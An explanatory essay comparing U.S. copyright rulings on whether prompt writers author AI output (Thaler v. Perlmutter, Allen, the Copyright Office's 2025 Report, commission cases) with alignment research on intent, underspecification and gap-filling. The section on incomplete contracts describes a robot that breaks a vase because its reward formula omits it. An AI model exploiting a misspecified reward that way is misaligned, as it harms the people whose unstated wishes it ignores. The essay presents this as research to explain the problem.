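# Creative control in copyright law and the specification of intent to AI

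## What copyright law and alignment research each ask about an instruction

A prompt is the instruction, usually text, that a person gives a generative AI system, and an output is what the system produces in response. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an article on how copyright law applies to such systems, gives the example prompt "a robot cowboy riding a rocket ship", which an image generator can turn into digital art. Suppose the resulting picture shows a brass cowboy swinging a lasso from a red rocket above a desert at dusk. The system added the brass, the lasso, the red and the desert to what the user specified in seven words.

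When someone uses AI to make a picture, lawyers have had to ask whether the user made it, because copyright initially belongs to authors. U.S. copyright authorities require an author to have creative control, which is the power to determine the expressive elements of a work. Alignment researchers study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, so they work on questions like whether the picture is the one the user wanted, although most of them worry about systems with more consequential jobs than making pictures.

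Answering either question requires finding out how much of the output can be traced to the instruction, which is why the two fields are worth comparing. The answers can still differ, because authorship doesn't depend on whether the result is what the person wanted. A photographer who misjudges the light is still the author of the disappointing photograph, and a patron doesn't become the author of a portrait by getting exactly the one she hoped for.

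### From a prompt to an output

The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, bases its view of prompts on how current AI systems work.

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. Lee and colleagues describe generative AI as a supply chain of eight stages: creative works, data, training datasets, training, fine-tuning, deployment, generation and a further round of adjustment. Most users see only generation. Before a user asks for a picture of a cowboy, other people have already chosen the pictures the model learned from, and those choices affect what the cowboy looks like if the user doesn't specify.

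Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, anything from a light dusting to complete static, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate, from the spoiled picture and its caption, what noise went in. Generating a picture runs this backwards:

1. A text encoder, itself a trained network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
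2. The system fills a canvas with random noise. A number called the seed fixes which noise it will be, and unless the user sets the seed, the software picks one at random.
3. The network takes in the noisy canvas and the numbers for the prompt, and estimates which part of the canvas is noise.
4. The system subtracts a little of that estimate and returns to step 3, often some dozens of times. The rough layout tends to settle early and the fine texture late.
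5. In many designs the canvas is a compressed version of the picture, so a last network expands it into pixels.

At step 3 many systems make two noise estimates, one with the prompt (ε_p) and one without it (ε_0), and combine them:

ε = ε_0 + w(ε_p − ε_0)

When w = 0, the prompt has no effect. When w = 1, the system uses the prompted estimate unchanged. Designers usually set w well above 1, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The prompt therefore influences every step but does not fix any pixel. Where it leaves a detail open, such as whether there is a lasso, the outcome depends on the starting noise and the training pictures. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025, hereafter "the Report"), users of the image generator Midjourney who repeat a prompt with the same seed get nearly identical pictures, though even systems with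 this setting cannot always guarantee perfect consistency.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours higher-scoring tokens. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would be drawn about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. Some image generators also work this way, using tokens that represent parts of an image.

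Some systems also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. The Report gives the example of ChatGPT, which turned users' requests into longer, more detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model. A user of such a system may never see the prompt that the image model received.

### Authors, ideas and expression

The U.S. Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time, and Congress used that power in the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act protects "original works of authorship" once they are fixed in a tangible medium, meaning written, recorded or saved in a lasting form. A picture file on a disk meets this requirement, but an improvised tune that nobody records does not, so it has no federal copyright. Copyright arises automatically when a work is fixed, but domestic authors generally have to register with the Copyright Office before they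 can sue an infringer, so a refusal from the Office matters.

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work is "original" only if it originates with its author and shows some creativity, though "even a slight amount will suffice". Rural had published a telephone book, and Feist copied listings from it for its own directory. Rural sued and lost, because nobody authors the fact that a subscriber has a certain number, and putting subscribers in alphabetical order took essentially no creativity. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which labour alone could earn protection.

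Because copyright requires so little creativity, disputes over AI pictures are usually about whether the creativity came from the person claiming the copyright, not whether the picture is creative enough. The brass cowboy would easily qualify if a person had drawn it. A user cannot support a claim to it by showing that they spent a whole weekend on prompts.

Copyright covers the expression of an idea, never the idea itself. Anyone may draw a robot cowboy on a rocket, even if they took the idea from an existing drawing, but they may not copy the particular form another artist gave it, such as the hat, the pose and the colours. The Copyright Office's case against prompts rests largely on this distinction. Its Report treats prompts as instructions that convey ideas, with the system largely responsible for the expression. A sufficiently creative prompt may have its own copyright as text, but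 this gives the writer no rights in the picture.

The Supreme Court first considered authorship of a machine-made work in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), where the defendant argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and so had no human author. The Court defined an author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin", and it credited the photograph to the photographer because he had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". That description is hard to apply to people who write prompts, because the software appears to do the translating.

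U.S. courts have also refused to recognize nonhuman authors. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required that a book its publishers attributed to spiritual beings contain some element of human creativity to be protected by copyright. In 2018 the same court held that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken.

### What U.S. authorities have decided about AI output

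The Copyright Office issued registration guidance on AI in March 2023. The Office repeated that an author must be human, and told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe what the human had contributed. Whether a work made with AI met the human authorship requirement would depend on the circumstances, particularly "how the AI tool operates" and how the applicant had used it. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that incorporated AI material, with each registration covering only the human contribution.

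In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked for public comment. It received more than 10,000 responses, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright at all, and published the Report in January 2025. The vast majority of commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI should stay outside copyright. They disagreed about detailed prompts, and the Office sided with the sceptics. It concluded that, given how generally available systems work today, "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control". Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), described the test as whether a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this test by contributing their own work, if it remains perceptible in the output, or by creatively arranging or modifying the output. The Office supported its position on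 prompts with case law on commissioned work and a picture of a cat that it had generated with AI. Its conclusion is provisional, since a technology that gave users more control might call for a different one.

Meanwhile, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler was pursuing a more extreme claim in court. In 2019 he had applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by an AI system he built and named the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit affirmed that decision on 18 March 2025.

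Judge Patricia Millett (2025) decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on the Copyright Act alone, without addressing the Constitution. The Act does not define "author", so she inferred the word's meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. An author's widow and children inherit certain rights, a transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. These provisions make no sense if "author" is replaced with "machine". She added that none of them is a condition of authorship (authors need not have children, for example), but that together they fit only human beings.

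The Copyright Office's rules had required a human author since 1973, and in 1978 a commission that Congress set up to study computers and copyright concluded that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. It added that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, in the way they direct. That was reasonable in 1978, but it does not describe an AI system that adds a lasso nobody asked for. If it did, the dispute over prompts would be easy to resolve in the users' favour.

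Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee and that he was therefore the author under the rule for works made for hire. The court answered that this rule also covers only works originally created by a human being.

None of this settles what a person who writes a prompt can own. Thaler had twice confirmed to the Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He first argued in the district court that he had given the machine instructions and directed it. That court held that he had waived the argument, and his one-sentence challenge on appeal was too little to revive it. The U.S. Court of Appeals called disagreements about how much AI contributed to a particular person's work "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed the machine as the picture's sole author. It also noted that the human authorship rule allows copyright in work made with AI, so long as the author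 is the person who "created, operated, or used" the system.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His petition, as recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026), concerned works that an AI system produces "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", so it too was about pictures with no human author. The Court refused without comment on 2 March 2026. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that both sides of the debate had invited the Court to clarify the status of substantially AI-generated works. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the appeals court's decision stands, with the same limits as before.

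That leaves the Report as the main official U.S. statement on prompts, but it is an agency's view and courts do not have to follow it. Millett cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that judges decide for themselves what a statute means. A court may decide how far prompting counts as authorship in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a Colorado case that was still pending in May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared.

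### What it means to do what someone wants

In her discussion of joint authors, Millett remarked that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". Much alignment research depends on talking as if machines do have intentions. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a now-standard definition of alignment in a 2018 post, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this property intent alignment to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

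Christiano's definition depends mainly on the word "trying." He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who does her best for an employer. She may misunderstand a request, or not know some relevant fact, and still be aligned. In one of his examples, an assistant buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. He separates alignment from competence and from the question of what H ought to want. He conceded that the definition was imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system.

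On this definition, a wrong picture does not prove misalignment. If the user wanted a crayon drawing for a child's birthday card but never mentioned crayons, a system that produced the brass cowboy at dusk may have done the best it could with seven words. A right picture does not prove alignment either, since a system with no tendency to serve the user could produce a crayon drawing by luck. Intent alignment depends on what inside the system led to the output, which is harder to observe than whether the user got what they wanted. Copyright has no counterpart to intent alignment. A commissioned painter's devotion to the patron's wishes does not make the patron any more of an author.

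Engineers also use "alignment" for a procedure, which is the last stage in the supply chain that Lee and colleagues describe. Developers rate prompts and outputs, and adjust the system so that it better meets both users' needs and the developers' own. A company's needs, such as legal compliance, can conflict with a user's request, and then "what H wants" depends on whether H is the company or the user.

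The phrase is ambiguous even for a single H. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow. The table applies his distinctions to the cowboy.

| What the system follows | What it does | The cowboy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Any robot cowboy on any rocket ship will do |
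| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Something fit for a child's birthday card, if the request makes that purpose clear |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | More of the styles the user has kept, fewer of those the user has deleted |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A different cowboy, if this one resembles a film studio's character and the user has not noticed |
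| Interests | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Perhaps a suggestion to stop at the fortieth version and go to bed |
| Values | What is morally right, as the individual or society defines it | No picture, if the user means to humiliate a classmate with it |

Gabriel found problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, behaviour, interests or values. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and his food did too. A system that follows intentions avoids this, but it needs a great deal of background knowledge to work out what people mean, and people sometimes intend harm. Behaviour is an unreliable guide because people often choose things that are bad for them. A system devoted to one person's interests may harm everyone else's. People also disagree about values, and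 Gabriel concluded that the task was to find principles for AI that people with different moral outlooks could all accept as fair.

The Copyright Office does not use most of this ladder. It compares the instruction with the output, and treats anything the user pictured but never put into the work as at best an idea. The unmentioned crayon therefore does not support a claim to authorship. An alignment researcher would call the omission underspecification, which means that the instruction leaves open something the person cares about. A good system would have guessed the crayon or asked. If the user had typed "rocket ship" while picturing a flying saucer, the problem would be misspecification, which means that the words describe something other than what the person wants. A system that followed those words faithfully would produce the wrong picture every time.

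## When a person who gives instructions counts as the author

People gave creative instructions to other people long before they gave them to AI systems, and some went to court over who had authored the result. The U.S. Copyright Office based its position on prompts largely on those disputes, mainly five of them. The person giving the instructions won outright in only one of the five, a case about a camera.

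### Five disputes over authorship

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the Supreme Court upheld a $600 judgment for Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, against a lithographic company over 85,000 copies of "Oscar Wilde No. 18", his portrait of the writer. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned for the Court that Sarony had given visible form to his own mental conception by posing and dressing Wilde and arranging the light and shade. In the Court's account, the camera was the only executor (the person or system that carries out the instructions), and it recorded whatever Sarony put in front of it.

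Sarony may have relied on assistants to stage the scene and work the camera. Jason Allen, who is suing the Copyright Office over a picture he made with Midjourney, cited a law review article by Christine Haight Farley that makes this claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls it irrelevant because the Supreme Court never considered it. That is a fair answer about precedent, but it also means that the case gives no guidance on how much of the staging a photographer may leave to others.

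*Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* concerned a sculpture made for a Christmas display. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington group that campaigned for homeless people, wanted a modern Nativity scene in which a homeless family huddles on a steam grate. It commissioned the figures from James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor. CCNV told him to show the family lying down, and when he proposed suitcases or shopping bags for their belongings, it insisted on a shopping cart. CCNV also built the base. The two sides later disagreed about plans to take the sculpture on tour, and each claimed the copyright.

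CCNV argued that it was Reid's employer because it had controlled the making of the sculpture. The law treats an employer as the author of what employees make in their jobs. The Supreme Court disagreed with CCNV in 1989. Reid was a skilled contractor who worked with his own tools in his own studio. The Court accepted that CCNV had directed him closely enough to get a sculpture that met its specifications, but held that control over the details of the product did not by itself make CCNV his employer. The Court left the trial court to decide whether CCNV was also a joint author with Reid, but the parties settled before any judge ruled on it.

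Three months later the Ninth Circuit considered a case in which the client had given much looser directions. Payday, a company that ran payrolls for the entertainment industry, had hired S.O.S. to write its software, and S.O.S. accused it of copying the programs without permission. Payday answered that its controller, Sharon Goodman, was a joint author, which would have made it free to copy them. In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.*, Judge Fletcher (1989) rejected the argument. Goodman had told the programmers what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data, but she had written none of the package's 236 programs and did not understand any computer language. Fletcher held that someone who merely describes what commissioned work "should do or look like" is not a joint author.

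She relied on *Whelan Associates v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory*, a 1985 decision about a client who had done considerably more than Goodman. The owner of a dental laboratory explained his business to the programmers in detail, dictated the software's functions and helped design some of the screens. The court still found that the programmer was the sole author. It compared the owner to someone who briefs an architect, and who does not become co-author of the drawings "no matter how detailed the ideas and limitations expressed by the owner".

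In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), the work was a set of architectural drawings. M.G.B., a builder, accused a rival of copying the floor plan of its "Islander II" house from an advertising flyer. M.G.B. had given an independent contractor a thumbnail sketch of the plan it wanted and had approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that M.G.B. was not an author because it had conveyed only ideas. That result is stricter than Goodman's. A floor-plan sketch has to show roughly where the rooms go, so the builder had already put some of its decisions on paper.

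The one client who did well was James Andrien, a real estate agent on Long Beach Island in New Jersey. He found the local chamber of commerce's map incomplete and hard to read, so he decided to make a better one. He collected tax maps and a divers' map of shipwrecks, surveyed landmarks and fishing sites himself, and worked out the scale by driving between intersections and reading his odometer. He then took everything to a printing firm, where an employee, Carolyn Haines, photographed the maps to bring them to a common scale, typed labels for the streets and pasted up a large working copy. Andrien testified that he spent about an hour at the shop almost every day for three weeks, "with me at her elbow practically".

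The trial court ruled against Andrien because he had done none of the layout. Judge Weis (1991), in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, reversed that ruling. By Andrien's account, Haines had acted like a stenographer, and the author of a dictated letter is the person who dictates it. But the appeals court had to accept this account at that stage, although testimony from the printing firm had cast some doubt on it. Weis sent the case back and noted that Haines might prove to be a joint author if she had been more involved than Andrien said.

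### The transcription test

Weis started from the Copyright Act's definition of a "fixed" work, which covers copies made "by or under the authority of the author". Authors can therefore have someone else make the copy, as novelists do when they send a manuscript to a press. But Weis required the copying to be "rote or mechanical transcription", without "intellectual modification or highly technical enhancement". His examples of work that fell outside this limit were the drawings in *M.G.B. Homes*, the program in *Whelan* and a computer-animated film from a third case, whose producer had suggested changes to the animator's work.

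The limit explains why Andrien could succeed where the dental laboratory's owner failed, although both men gave detailed directions. Andrien's printer had only to resize, label and paste, but somebody following the owner's directions still had to write a program, and two competent programmers would have written different ones. The test is therefore how much discretion the directions leave to the person carrying them out, and detail counts only so far as it reduces that discretion.

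The phrase "highly technical enhancement" fits this reading less well, because some very technical processes leave almost nothing to choose. Weis himself listed processing photographic plates, which takes skill, among the tasks a writer can leave to others. But in his three counterexamples, the skilled people also decided what the result would look like or how it would work. The most sensible interpretation is that technical skill matters when using it involves creative decisions. Otherwise an AI system would fail the test simply because it is complicated, however precisely it followed instructions.

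"Rote" must also allow the executor some decisions. Haines relettered the street names and added symbols for the dive sites, and somebody at the shop presumably had to work out where to fit a long name on a short street. Weis treated this kind of work as arranging the map so that the printer could photograph it. An executor can make choices like these without becoming an author or weakening the client's claim to authorship.

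To apply the test, suppose a woman writes a 300-word description of a scene for her son's birthday. In it, a robot cowboy rides a rocket over a desert, one hand on his hat, while three coyotes watch from a ridge. She sends the page to a printer and a painter with the same order, to make it into a two-by-three-foot poster by Friday.

A woman writes a description of a robot and some coyotes, and gives the same page to a printer to set as a poster and to a painter to paint. The printer picks a typeface and decides where the lines break, but he keeps her words in the order she wrote them, so she is the author of the text on the poster. The painter has far more to decide, including the shape of the robot's jaw, the distance to the ridge and whether the coyotes look frightened or amused. Another painter would have chosen differently. The woman is not the author of the painting, because she gave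 the painter only a brief.

A longer description would not help her much. With 3,000 words she could specify the jaw and the mood of the coyotes, but the painter would still decide every line and patch of colour. She would do better to give him a finished drawing with the colours marked on it and tell him to fill them in, which would make his job much more like Haines's.

The woman's page is finished expression if the product is a text, but only an idea if the product is a picture. Several people who sent comments to the U.S. Copyright Office argued that prompts raise this problem, because someone or something has to interpret the words to turn them into an image, and a user who leaves that to an AI system controls the result only indirectly.

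### Whether a prompt is like a commission

The U.S. Copyright Office treats a person who writes a prompt as similar to a client who commissions an artist. In its response to Allen, the Office compared him to an art collector who gives an artist general directions, reviews several attempts and accepts one. The collector would not be the author of the painting. Universal Music Group had offered the Office another comparison, to a person who asks a friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and later claims to have co-written it.

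Three copyright professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a user who instructs an AI system in enough detail for the output to reflect the user's "original conception of the work" should count as its author. This view has some support in *Sarony*, where the Supreme Court referred to the photographer's conceptions. However, Sarony had also arranged what the camera would record. The owner in *Whelan* had a detailed conception too, but he did not count as an author because the programmer wrote the code.

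Someone who sides with the professors could reply that in *Whelan*, as in all the commission cases, the client was competing with another person who had plainly created something. A ruling against the client still left the work with an author, whereas a ruling against a person who writes prompts can leave the picture with none. Perhaps the cases show only that clients lose to artists, and a client's directions would be enough for authorship if there were no artist.

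That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but it is hard to derive from the opinions. Fletcher looked for expression in what Goodman had supplied and found only "direction or ideas", without weighing Goodman's contribution against the programmers'. Goodman would still have written no code if the programmers had been machines.

The U.S. Copyright Office itself noted that the analogy is imperfect, because a client can direct and oversee a human artist and understand what the artist contributes, while someone who types a prompt cannot do this with the internal workings of an AI system. The Office added that users could, in theory, someday have so much control that the system's contribution would be rote or mechanical.

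The difference makes the user's claim weaker than the client's. But clients usually lose anyway, so better oversight of AI systems would not be enough to make users authors. In its response to Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office mentioned image models from early 2025 that let people edit a picture through requests in plain English, but said that his case did not concern them. A user of such a model can ask for a shopping cart instead of suitcases and may well get one without losing the rest of the picture. That gives the user roughly the same say over the details that CCNV had over Reid's work, which the Supreme Court did not think was enough to make CCNV the author as Reid's employer.

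A human artist can give a client rights in a work by becoming the client's employee or joint author, or by signing over the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office ruled out the first route for AI systems because they cannot make binding contracts, and the second because they are not authors and cannot intend to merge their work with a user's. An AI system also has no copyright to sign over.

Quimbee's summary of a later case, *Arthur Rutenberg Homes, Inc. v. Drew Homes, Inc.*, describes a company that hired architects to draw houses and agreed with them orally that it would own the drawings. In 1988 the company registered itself as the author, claiming that the drawings were works made for hire. Two years later, *M.G.B. Homes* held that the work-made-for-hire rule does not make a client the author of an independent contractor's floor plans. Such a client can still ask the architects for a written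 transfer. A person with an AI-generated picture has nobody to ask, because the company that runs the system can promise not to claim the picture but cannot transfer a copyright that never existed.

Joint authorship does not give a user of an AI system a way around this, because the machine cannot be the other author. Courts disagree about how much a joint author has to contribute, which matters to a client who works with a human artist. The Ninth Circuit requires a contribution that could have its own copyright. Weis left the question open, and for the looser view he cited non-binding remarks in the 1988 appeals court decision in CCNV's case. The Copyright Office cites the same page of that decision for nearly the opposite point, that detailed suggestions and directions contribute only ideas.

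### Instructions as incomplete contracts

A commission is also a contract, and lawyers and economists have long studied contracts that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this research to AI.

A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee every situation, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some things that matter to the parties, such as whether a sculptor did his best, are also very hard to prove in court. CCNV and Reid signed nothing, and neither ever brought up copyright, so the Copyright Act determined who owned it.

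Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems are in the same position. They consider systems that choose actions to maximize a reward function, a formula that scores results. The designer writes a formula that matches her preferences in the situations she has thought about. In other situations, the formula may omit something she cares about, and the system will then act as though that thing had no value.

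In their main example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. Suppose it gets 10 points for each box and loses 1 point for each second it takes. Walking through the vase takes four seconds and scores 6. Going around takes six seconds and scores 4, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer would have put the loss of the vase at 50 points, the direct route was worth −44 to her. The formula had the right values for boxes and time but no term for the vase.

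A human mover would walk around the vase, even though his contract probably would not mention vases either. He knows that people don't want their things broken, and if he forgot, a court could hold him to an unwritten duty of reasonable care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that incomplete contracts work as well as they do because law and custom supply the missing terms. They propose that alignment researchers build systems that can likewise work out which unwritten terms apply.

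They also draw on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable parts pull effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends heavily on test scores has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out, and a flat salary may produce better teaching. The robot's designer faces a similar problem, because doubling the penalty for each second expresses her wish for speed more strongly but also gives the robot even more reason to go through the vase.

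The weak point of the comparison is that the mover shares most of his employer's assumptions and has a reputation to protect, while a robot has neither unless somebody builds in a substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered a research agenda for building one, but not a method. Language models have changed part of the problem since 2018, because a system trained on a vast amount of human writing has plenty of information about how people treat vases, although it may not act on it.

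Judges applying the transcription test count the executor's discretion against the instructing person's claim to authorship. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assume that some discretion will always remain, and they want the executor to use it as that person would have wished. The robot broke the vase because it did exactly what its formula rewarded, as mechanically as a stenographer takes dictation.

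The woman with the birthday poster would have reason to want both kinds of executor. If her page ends with "Happy brithday", a purely rote printer would print the typo, while a good one would correct it or phone her. The correction is too small to affect who wrote the text, so she can have a helpful printer and still be the author. With the painter, she has to choose between help and authorship, because the more he uses his own judgment to paint a cowboy her son will love, the less of the painting is hers.

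## What prompts leave out and how the system fills it in

To illustrate its view of prompts in the Report, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also included fog, a storm, "highly detailed wood", soft bright light, a medium shot with the subject in the centre, and several terms used to get sharper pictures, such as "8k".

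Gemini produced a cat with spectacles and a pipe, but left out the detailed wood specified in the prompt. The Office then listed details that Gemini had filled in without instruction, including the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression. The "incongruous human hand" holding the newspaper was not in the prompt either.

The prompt is itself unclear. "Wood" could mean a panelled study or a forest, and the mentions of fog and a storm don't settle which. A storm is also hard to combine with bright, soft light. Some apparent failures to follow the prompt may therefore come from the prompt itself, and one picture from one system can't show how often the prompt or the system is the cause. The list of unrequested details is better evidence, because a clearer prompt of the same length would have left just as many things open.

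The table sorts some of the picture's elements, on the assumption that the user wanted a funny picture and did not mind what sort of cat was in it.

| Element | Example | Does it help the user's claim to authorship? | Did the user get what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified and followed | The spectacles and the pipe | A little | Yes |
| Specified and ignored | The detailed wood | No | No |
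| Unspecified and welcome | The breed | No | Yes |
| Unspecified and unwelcome | The human hand | No | No |

The spectacles support the user's claim to authorship only slightly, because the Office regards a cat in spectacles as an idea and Gemini chose the frames. The missing wood, the cat's breed and the hand all weaken that claim in the same way, since the user determined none of them.

An alignment researcher has to separate the wood, the hand and the breed, because they call for different responses. Gemini failed to follow the instruction about the wood. The hand is bad gap-filling, a poor choice where the prompt left something open. The breed is good gap-filling and needs no repair. But the prompt and the picture alone do not show which gap-filling was good, because a user who wanted a portrait of her own Siamese could have typed the same words and been disappointed by any other breed.

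### Midjourney's manual, a bunny and a hologram

The U.S. Copyright Office extended this argument in January 2026, in its response to Jason Allen's lawsuit. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, so the Office could not compare his final prompt with his picture and relied instead on Midjourney's manual and other people's pictures.

Midjourney advised its users to write short, simple sentences about the main concepts. It suggested thinking about categories such as subject, medium, lighting and mood, with sample answers like "soft" and "calm". It told them that "super-long prompts aren't always better" and that anything they left unsaid "may surprise you". The Copyright Office argued that even a combination of such choices, such as soft lighting, muted colours and a sedate mood, is still an idea that could lead to very different pictures.

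The manual also mentioned that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. A likely reason is that captions usually describe what is in a picture, so the word "cake" mostly appeared with pictures of cake in training. The user said exactly what she wanted, so the fault was in the execution. On Christiano's definition, it would count as incompetence, not misalignment.

Two of the Office's examples came from its file on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova illustrated with Midjourney. One prompt read "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy". Midjourney returned four pictures with different bunnies, poses, floors and rainbows. Several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

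The other, longer prompt described Raya as an elderly white woman with curly hair, a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The Office described the resulting picture as having a generic science-fiction setting, with no recognizable *Star Trek* ship and no elderly woman. Midjourney also added a viewscreen and the content displayed on it.

These examples are good evidence about the Midjourney of 2022 and 2023, which is all the Office needed for Allen's case. They are weaker evidence about current systems, which follow instructions much better and would probably get the ears right. But following the prompt more closely would not determine the floor under the bunny, because the prompt did not mention one.

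### When the system rewrites the prompt

Some systems widen the gap between the user's prompt and the picture by rewriting the prompt first, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the user's lack of control "even clearer" in these cases.

Suppose a user types the seven words about a robot cowboy on a rocket ship, and a language model expands them to eighty, adding the brass, the lasso and the desert at dusk. Even if the image model followed all eighty words perfectly, the lasso would still have come from the language model, not the user. If a user writes all eighty words herself, the language model may drop or replace some of them before they reach the image model, so she cannot rely on precise wording. The Office added that better automatic rewriting might reduce users' control further and strengthen its conclusion.

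Rewriting can still give users more of what they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system rewrote users' instructions to make up for what they had left out, and the responses improved. A user who forgot to say that a picture was for a child's birthday card would be glad if the rewriter worked that out from the rest of the conversation.

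But some rewriters are designed for other purposes. The Office cites a 2023 paper by Siddhartha Datta and colleagues, whose model turns one prompt into several longer ones. The model adds keywords that improve image quality and "interesting additional details" that make the pictures more varied. This variety makes it more likely that one picture will suit the user, but the details are not inferences about what that particular user wants. Both kinds of rewriting are equally bad for the user's claim to authorship, but for alignment it matters a great deal whether the added words are a guess at what the user wants.

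### Whether a more detailed prompt would be enough

Some scholars think a user could close the gap by writing more. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Sag (2023) began by conceding that simple prompts are not enough. He showed the senators a picture he had made by asking Midjourney for a photorealistic law professor outside the Senate. He disclaimed any copyright in it because he'd had no idea what the system would produce from such general instructions.

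He then argued that this was true of his prompt but not of prompts in general, and he saw no reason in principle why a prompt could not be detailed enough to make its writer an author. He, Samuelson and Sprigman later put this view to the Copyright Office.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that a highly detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, but said that such prompts do not, at present, "control how the AI system processes them". Commenters had sent it examples of detailed prompts where the system left out some requested elements and added others the user had not requested.

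Better systems could defeat that answer. In its response to Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office added an argument that would hold even if the systems improved. It said that a written description of a complex image, however detailed, will inevitably leave out important elements, and that Midjourney will randomize them.

As a general rule about text, this goes too far. A user could type a colour for each of the 1,024 squares in a 32-by-32 grid and tell the system to fill them in. If the system complied, its work would be as mechanical as a stenographer's, and the user would be the author of whatever the squares depicted. Some commenters who opposed the professors allowed for cases like this. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, said a description would need "an extremely high degree of precision" to support a claim to a picture. The Authors Guild thought some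 prompts might be directive enough, but expected them to be rare.

The professors therefore seem to be right about the principle, but it would help few current users of image generators. Hardly anyone writes prompts that resemble the grid, and someone with the patience to write one could draw the image instead.

Nobody has said where authorship begins between seven words and 1,024 colours. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026), a law review article, complains that the authorities who refused protection for AI works kept implying that enough human input would qualify but never said how much. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office did not clearly explain why a user with enough influence over the result cannot count as directing the process. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, sided with the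 professors and wrote that he would be as upset if someone put his AI picture on T-shirts as if they had used the text of his newsletter. Many users probably feel the same way, but that does not show how much of the picture they controlled.

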